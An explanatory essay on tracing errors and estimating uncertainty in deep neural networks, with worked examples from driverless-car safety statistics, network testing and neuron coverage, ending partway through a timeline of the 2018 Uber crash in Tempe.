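# Error traceability and uncertainty estimation in deep neural networks

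## What it means to trace an error and to measure uncertainty

Error traceability is the ability to follow a wrong output back to the part, weights or data that caused it. Uncertainty estimation gives each output a measure of how much a user should trust it. Engineers want both from any system that can hurt people, but deep neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition and all large language models, provide neither reliably. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no person chose. It also returns an answer to every input, including inputs its training did not prepare it for.

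In a simplified driving system, software cuts each object out of the picture from a car's forward-facing camera, and a network assigns the object one label from a fixed list: pedestrian, cyclist, car or traffic sign. Real driving systems usually do somewhat more. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe object detection as a task in which the network also outputs a rectangular box for each object and must handle any number of objects. Errors can occur even in the labelling step alone. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out that the networks in driving systems can fail to detect road users such as pedestrians, and that people can be injured or die as a result.

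### From pixels to a label

The network receives the image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels makes 30,000 numbers. They pass through a series of layers, and in the basic design each layer takes the list $u$ from the layer before it and computes

$$\sigma(Wu + b)$$

Here $W$ is a grid of numbers, the weights, and $b$ is a shorter list of numbers, the biases, which people often loosely count among the weights. A common choice for the function $\sigma$ replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry in the resulting list is the output of one neuron. With that choice of $\sigma$, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. A first layer of 1,000 such neurons would need 30 million weights for the small image above. Networks for images need fewer weights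 because they reuse one small set at every position in the picture, but the totals are still large. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that a typical deep-learning system may have hundreds of millions of weights, and many networks now have far more.

The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into probabilities:

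$$v_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(u_j)}$$

Suppose there are three classes, and the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for traffic sign. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest, 84%, is the softmax confidence. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding ten to all three logits would not change them. The three probabilities always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these" unless the engineers include it as a class.

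Before training, the weights are random and the labels worthless. Training needs a large set of images to which people have already attached the right label, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A usual loss for classification is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the image above it is 0.17 if the object really is a pedestrian and 2.17 if it is a cyclist. Simply counting mistakes would seem more natural, but the count does not change when a weight moves by a hair, so it offers no hint about which way to move the weight. The logarithmic loss does. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how the average loss over the training set, $\mathcal{R}$, responds to a small change in each weight, and then shifts all the weights $\phi$ a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers it:

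$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^{t} - \lambda \nabla_{\phi} \mathcal{R}$$

The computer repeats this step many times. Engineers then measure the finished network on labelled images that they held back from training.

Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, partly because there are so many. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes training as a search through possible programs, in which people supply the examples and a rough skeleton and the optimisation fills in the rest. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) gives what is probably the deeper reason. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" into smaller problems and specify each one exactly, they could program the solutions themselves and would not need a network. Computer vision researchers tried this for decades, and networks then outperformed their designs. More careful engineering would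 therefore not have given the network a readable internal design.

### Following a wrong output through ordinary code

Ordinary software also fails, but programmers have a method for finding out why. Zeller's lecture slides on debugging, *How Failures Come to be*, work through a short program for sorting numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it prints 7 8 9. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 11, although the user never typed a zero. The printed zero is the first entry of the program's list, and the sorting routine was the last code to change that list. Printing the list when the routine starts shows three entries, 11, 14 and 0, where there should be two. The main program had passed the routine the wrong length, a variable `argc` that counts the program's own name along with the numbers. Changing `argc` to `argc - 1` on that line makes the program print 11 14.

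Zeller calls the mistake in the code a defect, the wrong value it produces in memory an infection, and the wrong output that a user sees a failure. Every failure traces back to an infection, and every infection to a defect, but a defect does not always cause a failure. For example, the faulty line also ran on the input 9, 8 and 7, but the stray fourth value happened to sort to the end and did not appear on the screen.

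Now suppose the car's network labels a pedestrian as a traffic sign. An engineer can run the image again and print every number in every layer, but no number will be recognizably wrong in the way that a list with three entries is when there should be two. Each multiplication and addition was correct. Zeller's method works because a person knows what a correct intermediate state looks like and can find the step at which it goes wrong, but nobody knows what the 417th neuron of the third layer should have output for this pedestrian. The path of execution does little to narrow the search either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, whereas a run of ordinary code skips the branches it does not need.

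### Two senses of traceability

Bezzecchi and his co-authors work for aircraft and avionics companies, where "traceability" usually means requirements traceability, the recorded links from each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and back. In an example from Aravantinos and Diehl, the programmer links a function to requirement REQ_123 by typing that number in a comment above the function. Engineers can use such links to find functions with no requirement, which may be superfluous or introduce unwanted behaviour, and requirements with no function, which have often been forgotten. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers refine broad requirements into low-level ones, precise enough for a programmer to write the code with no further information. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing networks against requirements, states that critical systems such as aircraft and medical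 devices also need links from each test to the requirement it gives evidence for.

Error traceability starts from one failure and looks for its cause. A system can have it without requirements traceability, and vice versa. In his slides, Zeller finds the faulty line of the sorting program in a few steps without a requirements document. An inspector could have learned why the sorting routine exists from a comment reading REQ_123 above it, but not why the program printed a zero.

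Neural networks also make requirements traceability difficult, because people cannot interpret the weights and so have little to link a requirement to. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts that the usual refinement of requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and holds that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process. Camera input adds to the difficulty, because a formal specification would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values.

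Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose linking requirements to what people did choose, namely the training images, the arrangement of layers and the training settings. Suppose the requirement is that the network shall recognise obstacles in an urban context. Every training image is urban, so linking each image to that requirement does not justify including any particular one. Aravantinos and Diehl would first divide "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and then link each image to the part it shows.

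Records of this kind also help find causes, up to a point. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect engineers and auditors to use a documented history, from raw data to the finished model, to identify the root causes of anomalies. An engineer with such a history might discover that the training set contained no pedestrians in rain ponchos, but could not determine from the history alone whether that gap caused this particular error.

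### Two kinds of uncertainty

Nobody has time to look for causes while the pedestrian is in front of the car. A warning that the label may be wrong would help then, and there are two quite different reasons to give one.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, a blurred image taken at dusk could show either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Even with thousands more correctly labelled images like it, the best possible network could only learn how often such images show each one and output those proportions.

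Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it. Suppose a moose steps onto the road, and the training set contained no moose. Even if the image is sharp, two networks that fit the training images equally well could disagree about it, because those images did little to determine how the weights respond to such a shape. Adding labeled moose images to the training set would remove much of this uncertainty.

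Both kinds of uncertainty can lead to the same probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would answer fifty-fifty in both cases, although more information, such as a dictionary entry, would settle only the question about the word. A single probability therefore cannot separate the two kinds, but Bayesian methods provide a formula that splits the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The split is useful in practice because the car can slow down and wait for a better view of the smear, while the moose gives the engineers a reason to collect more images.

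The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. If the car has radar as well as a camera, the smears may separate cleanly into people on foot and people on bicycles, and uncertainty that was irreducible with the camera alone disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping classes that become separable once the learner has a second measurement. They add that fitting a model to the richer data is harder and takes more examples, so the epistemic part grows. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. That seems right, and it means a figure for aleatoric uncertainty is hard to interpret without knowing which sensors and what type of model it is based on.

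### When the numbers can mislead

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the objects it labels with 80% confidence, it should label 80% correctly. Calibration describes a group of answers, so it does not guarantee that any one of them is right. Softmax confidence is often not calibrated.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those in its training set, as when a car trained on summer roads drives through snow. Even a change in how common the classes are can spoil calibration. Suppose a network that only separates pedestrians from everything else is perfectly calibrated on a training set in which half the objects are pedestrians, but on the road only one object in a hundred is a pedestrian. An output of 90% implies that the image is nine times as probable for a pedestrian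 as for anything else, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that an object on the road with this output is a pedestrian is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.99), or about 8%. Engineers can easily correct for this if they know both proportions and the images within each class look the same as before, but Duarte and colleagues note that in practice the true proportion may be unknown.

An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike anything in the training data, such as the moose. Softmax will still divide 100% probability among pedestrian, cyclist, car and traffic sign. No method solves this problem entirely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that if the data may change suddenly, assessing the uncertainty itself becomes difficult, and perhaps impossible. Similarly, one can estimate a coin's bias from many tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses.

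### How the two gaps are connected

In the earlier example, the network labels a pedestrian as a traffic sign. If its confidence is 95%, neither the braking software nor the driver gets any indication that the label may be wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg argue for uncertainty estimates in general because a confident wrong answer may go unquestioned, while a report of high uncertainty gives a person the chance to intervene before the decision. After the accident, the engineers have the image, the weights and all the intermediate values, but they still cannot identify the cause. The usual repair, as Karpathy describes it in *Software 2.0*, is to add more labelled examples of the failed case. Retraining on them can change weights throughout the network, and the engineers may see the correct label afterwards without ever learning why the original was wrong.

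Each gap also makes the other worse. Most wrong labels cause no accident, so unless they are flagged at the time, they may never reach anyone who could investigate them. Karpathy warns that networks can "silently fail", for instance by absorbing biases in their training data. Engineers who do not know what causes the errors will, in turn, struggle to predict whether the uncertainty estimate will rise on the next one.

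A good uncertainty estimate would help somewhat with the diagnosis. High epistemic uncertainty suggests a gap in the training data, and high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to check the camera. Neither identifies the weights or training images that caused the error. If the training set's labellers had consistently marked pedestrians in high-visibility jackets as traffic signs, the network could repeat their mistake with low uncertainty of both kinds.

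## What tests of a system and of its network can show

Testing could expose a mistake like the one about high-visibility jackets before it hurts anyone, if someone tests the right case. Engineers test at two levels. In system-level testing, they judge a complete product, such as a car, only by what it does. In component testing, they examine one part that has its own inputs and outputs, such as the network that labels pedestrians. The public mostly hears about system-level tests of cars, usually as a number of miles driven.

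### The price of proving that a failure is rare

Suppose that a car has the same probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a fatal crash is then $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record of $n$ miles, engineers can rule out at 95% confidence every value of $p$ that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

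$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To show that something happens less than once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive three million miles without it happening at all.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual vehicle parts, which would lower the figure to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept that level of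 confidence about whether a car kills more often than human drivers do.

The 275 million miles is a lower bound, since it assumes that nobody dies. If one person does, the engineers must also count the records with exactly one death, and the same reasoning gives about $4.74/p$, or 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it lies below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, those would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more driving, because halving the death rate doubles the distance needed to observe the same number of deaths.

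Injury rates can be tested in far fewer miles than death rates. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. A company can therefore learn fairly soon whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, while still knowing very little about whether they kill people less often.

### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

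The calculation above leaves out everything engineers learned about the car before it reached the road. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge in a prior, which gives a probability for each possible death rate, and then updates the prior with the miles driven. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when the data include few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on the parts of the prior that were chosen without evidence.

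*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend. In the main example, they are 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, and certain that no car can do better than one fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles, since tyres and engines also fail. Many priors fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

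If nobody has died, the worst prior has only two points. It puts 90% of the probability on a car exactly a hundred times safer than a human, with rate $\epsilon = 1.09\times10^{-10}$ per mile, and the other 10% on a car just barely worse than the human rate $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$. The engineers need enough miles for

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n} = 0.95$$

If the engineers start out 90% confident that the car is safe, the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, slightly more than double. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineers start out only 10% confident, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

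Most of the reduction in test driving therefore comes from a demanding prior. To conclude that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, engineers must already be 90% sure that it is a hundred times safer. Establishing the stronger claim by driving alone would take over 27 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. This system would contain no neural network, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They concede that nobody yet knows how to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people now want from driverless cars.

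By the same formula, a single death raises the distance required for the claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior then has its 90% on the nearly perfect car, with its one fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles, instead of on the car that is a hundred times safer. The nearly perfect car would almost never have killed anyone in the test, so the death is strong evidence against the only hypothesis that favoured the car. Zhao and colleagues also compare their method with an ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all death rates as equally likely. Supporting a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death takes 1.15 billion miles with the ordinary analysis and 3.9 billion with theirs. After 43 deaths, and with a limit of 0.87, the figures are 6.4 billion and 79 billion.

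These penalties seem too harsh if taken literally, since no engineer believes that a car is either nearly perfect or worse than a human. They are this large because the prior specifies so little, and anyone who can defend a more detailed prior will get smaller ones. But a company that relies on the 69 million figure should know beforehand how much one death would weaken its argument.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

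Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock's paper called for ten years earlier. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

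| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

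Waymo's reported crash reductions depend on the human benchmark used for comparison. The benchmarking method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For injuries it also adds unreported crashes, which national estimates put at 32%. Each step is reasonable, but each can change the result. The human injury rate in the benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so part of the difference between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles comes from the human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*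 (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid unless geography, road type and operating conditions also match.

In July 2026, three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published an outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started with 1,692 federal reports on crashes of highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not really crashes, did not happen on public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas people often do not report a dented bumper, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

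That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did.

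The study judges crashes independently but relies on mileage data that only Waymo can supply. It also shows how much a human benchmark can vary with the method used to calculate it. Teoh and colleagues find 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers around San Francisco, less than a fifth of the figure that Waymo uses. They include the whole urban area, do not weight it towards the busy streets where robotaxis work, and do not adjust for unreported injuries. Across all cities, their human injury rate is 1.49. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still less than half of that, even though it includes minor injuries that human drivers might not have reported. The exact size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error in the benchmark would eliminate it.

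Some of that advantage has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues note that a rate below that average does not make a deployment "safe". The comparison still shows what happens when such cars replace the drivers now on the road.

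The figures also apply to only one company. Other operators publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for all operators, which requires no mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes fell the most, but a mix of crash types cannot show how often a company's cars crash.

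### Deaths alone

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in the row for serious injuries, so the 95% reduction mostly reflects nonfatal injuries.

In the insurance institute's study, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the study's rate, a rough estimate for Waymo's first 50 million miles is 1.1 involvements. There were none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

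Over 271.3 million miles one would expect about six. Having none would have been strong evidence, but Waymo's record includes a fatal crash. In September 2025 an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian, according to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A motorcyclist hit it from behind. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist and drove away. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but the human benchmark also counts drivers who were not at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this crash.

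Waymo's cars have been involved in more than one fatal crash. If human drivers would be expected to have six over the same distance, a fleet that was no safer would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and each further crash weakens the case that the cars reduce deaths. Waymo's caution about making that claim therefore seems justified. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the same violent impacts often cause both, but it is not direct evidence of one. The public may judge the cars before there is enough data. Uber's programme did not survive the death of a pedestrian whom one of its test cars struck in 2018.

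### The car and the roads do not stay the same

All these calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of one unchanging car, but Waymo's total includes every software release since its driverless service began. The company defends this on the grounds that studies of automatic braking pool many manufacturers, and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group. Both points are true, but the pooled figure is an average over past versions, so it may not describe the newest version, which passengers ride in.

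The roads Waymo's cars drive on also changed. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so more than a third of the current total came from the next six months or from Atlanta, which the earlier total left out. In June 2026 the company wrote that its operating environment had "changed substantially", with airport trips and a larger Bay Area service among the additions. None of its cities has much snow. The published comparison also excludes freeways, and a good record on city streets would not reveal problems with freeway driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) carries a headline about a recall of almost 3,900 Waymo cars for driving into freeway construction zones.

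*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the conservative method to a new version of a system whose old version already has a driving record. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough, with the strong prior, to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

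In the last result, the engineers seem better off forgetting the old version, which looks absurd. This happens because they had a strong belief about the old version itself, that it was probably a hundred times safer than a human, but they believe only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. In the worst case, their 20% doubt is about a new version that has lost everything that made the old one safe, and no number of miles driven by the old version is evidence against that. The same calculation applies when a system moves from one city to another. Engineers who retrain a network can rarely justify being 99% sure that nothing got worse.

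Test miles may also not be independent, because a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analyze how doubt about independence affects a safety claim. They find that assuming independence sometimes makes the claim too optimistic and sometimes does no harm. Surprisingly, engineers who start with too little confidence can become less confident after a long run of successes, because the run begins to suggest that the test results are correlated.

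The changes are less worrying for common crashes than they sound. Waymo's crash rates have stayed well below the human benchmark as it added cities and updated its software, and Teoh and colleagues note that the 68% reduction they found is in line with reductions of 64% and 55% in earlier studies. If new versions were often much worse, it would probably have shown in these rates by now. Deaths are too rare to check this way, because no single release covers enough miles.

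### Choosing the scenarios

Much of driving is uneventful, so an hour on an empty road shows very little about a car. Developers therefore also use scenario-based testing, in which they put the car in situations they expect to be difficult, such as a child running out from behind a van or a lorry ahead shedding its load. They usually do this in a simulator. Scenario-based testing produces more difficult cases per hour than driving does, but it is harder to say what passing them proves.

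Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that current practice cannot say when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards, whether the chosen scenarios improve safety more than ordinary driving would, or how errors in the simulator affect the result. Someone may report that a car passed every scenario in a catalogue of ten thousand, but the catalogue has no fixed relation to what the car will meet on the road. To get a risk from such tests, one has to divide driving into types of scenario and calculate

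$$\theta = \sum_{i} \theta_i \, w_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure in scenarios of type $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of real driving that consists of that type. Test engineers usually estimate the first and seldom know the second, which also shifts whenever a city digs up its roads.

The third doubt, perhaps the least obvious, is that difficult scenarios may expose fewer faults than random tests. Suppose that engineers run 1,000 tests, 100 for each of ten types of scenario. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1% of the scenarios of a single type, so the 100 tests of that type have a 63% chance of exposing it. If the engineers instead draw all 1,000 tests at random from ordinary driving, their chance of finding the fault depends on how common that type is. If it makes up one scenario in a thousand, the tests will include it about once and have only a 1% chance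 of exposing the fault. If it makes up half of all driving, the tests will include it about 500 times and have a more than 99% chance.

The random tests find the fault that matters more, because it causes 500 times as many failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the bugs each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team can fix many such bugs and hardly improve the product. Neither method is better in every case, because the choice depends on where the faults are, which nobody knows.

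Simulators add errors of their own. In an example with invented numbers, Zhao and colleagues compare a car's near misses on the road and in simulation. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want to be 95% sure that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. This check works because near misses are common enough. If it counted deaths instead, the 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain none, and an inaccurate simulator that also produced none would pass. Engineers would then again have to rely on prior confidence, based on how the simulator was built.

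When a self-driving car fails a test scenario, engineers can repeat the conditions, which helps them trace the error more than a crash rate does. They still do not know whether the camera, the network or the path-planning software was responsible, and a car may pass a scenario because one part compensated for an error in another.

### Testing the network by itself

Testing the network alone avoids some of these difficulties. Testers can run it on a million labelled images in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk, and a wrong output is plainly the network's error. Mistakes are also common enough to count. The formula from the beginning also applies. If a network labels 10,000 images without an error, its error rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. But this bound holds only for images from the same source as the test images, normally the collection that also supplied the training images.

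D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined how much networks with similar scores on such a test can differ under other conditions. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies had the same design, data and settings and differed only in the random numbers used in training, such as the starting weights. On held-out photographs they performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on photographs altered to imitate conditions in use. On pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so most copies scored between about 15% and 25%.

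Held-out accuracy would have given an engineer choosing among the 50 copies no reason to prefer one at the top of that range to one at the bottom. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Many different networks can fit the training data and do well on the usual test, and chance determines which one the engineer gets. They also found the problem in networks that detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Networks that differed only in the random numbers used in the last stage of training performed about equally on the standard test, but performed differently on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training set.

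The size of the effect depended on the condition. On images with altered brightness, the 50 copies averaged 60.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On a separate collection of household objects in unusual positions, they averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Even on pixelated images, all the copies lost over 50 points, much more than the differences between them. Distribution shift thus caused most of the loss in accuracy, and underspecification made the loss less predictable. Engineers can detect both by testing on pixelated images, but only if they think to include pixelation in their tests.

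### Neuron coverage

Programmers can gauge what their tests have missed in ordinary code by measuring the share of lines the tests execute, since tests cannot show a fault in a line they never run. This measure does not carry over to neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2017) found that ten test inputs were enough to execute every line of code in the networks it studied.

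They proposed to count neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, where a neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input. For a set of tests $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

$$\text{neuron coverage}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{output of } n \text{ on } x > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

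Suppose a network has four neurons, and a neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds 0.5. One image gives outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which activates the first and third neurons. A second gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which activates the first and second. Together the images activate three of the four neurons, so neuron coverage is 75%. Another hundred images that activate only the first and third neurons would not raise it. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, ten inputs ran all the code but reached at most 34% neuron coverage.

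*DeepXplore* also presents a program that generates tests. The program takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an image step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate inactive neurons. Disagreement reveals an error without a human label, because the networks cannot all be right. The program found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving network steered towards the guard rail when the image was darkened. These results show that the search finds errors, but not that neuron coverage was responsible, because the program also searched for disagreement directly.

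Li, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Many tests of this kind use adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network get them wrong. Li and colleagues found such images almost everywhere in the space that neuron coverage and its more detailed successors divide up, so a search for errors will find some almost anywhere in that space. With natural images, they found no strong correlation between how much of the network a test set activated and how many errors it revealed. They describe the experiments in this short paper as preliminary.

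In a later, larger study, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang, Gulzar and colleagues modified existing methods for making adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards activating more neurons, then compared the resulting sets of tests. Sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer errors, contained less natural-looking images and were more biased towards certain labels, so trying to maximise coverage would have made the tests worse. These images had been altered to raise coverage, and the result might not hold for unaltered ones that happen to activate more neurons, although Li and colleagues had found no benefit from higher coverage in ordinary photographs either.

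These failures plausibly occur because activating a neuron reveals less than running a line of code. Running a faulty line is often enough to expose the fault. But a neuron rarely does one job on its own, and a tester learns little about how it combines with thousands of others by checking whether its output passes 0.5. A network might activate every neuron on pictures of cyclists and cars and still mislabel a pedestrian in a rain poncho.

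In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accept that older versions of neuron coverage correlate poorly with the quality of a set of tests, and they propose a different measure. It is based on how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together. It tracks the diversity of the tests much more closely than the older versions do, for text as well as images. Diverse tests are useful, but they don't necessarily find the errors that matter in use.

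*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah, Briand and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a given measure predicts the share of a particular network's faults that a set of tests will find. It treats groups of similar misclassified images as faults, draws many subsets of the training data, and fits a curve from each subset's score to the share of faults it reveals. Engineers can then use the curve to judge a new set of tests. The best measure was how many deliberately and slightly damaged copies of the network the tests could tell from the original. Its predictions correlated with the true shares with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 in every case, a much better result than any for neuron coverage. However, the curve comes from the training data, so if those data show only summer roads, a set of tests can be rated highly even though it includes no snow.

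Networks can also be tested against requirements for their behavior. *RBT4DNN* (2025) takes a requirement such as "if a pedestrian is close ahead, the car shall not accelerate", uses an image generator to produce pictures that match the condition, and checks the network's output against the required behavior. Testers can then request snow or rain ponchos without waiting to photograph them. But the generator has to depict them faithfully, as a simulator would, and people still have to think of which conditions to test. When the network fails, engineers know which requirement it broke and have images that produce the failure, but they don't know which weights or training images caused it.

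## Where error tracing stops in a system that contains a network

A car contains many components, so engineers who investigate a crash first have to find out which of them failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The public record of the search for what failed is unusually detailed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data from Uber and published a timeline of what the software did in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

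### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combined the signals, gave each object a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and predicted its path. If that path crossed the car's own, the car was supposed to change its plan or brake.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
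|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
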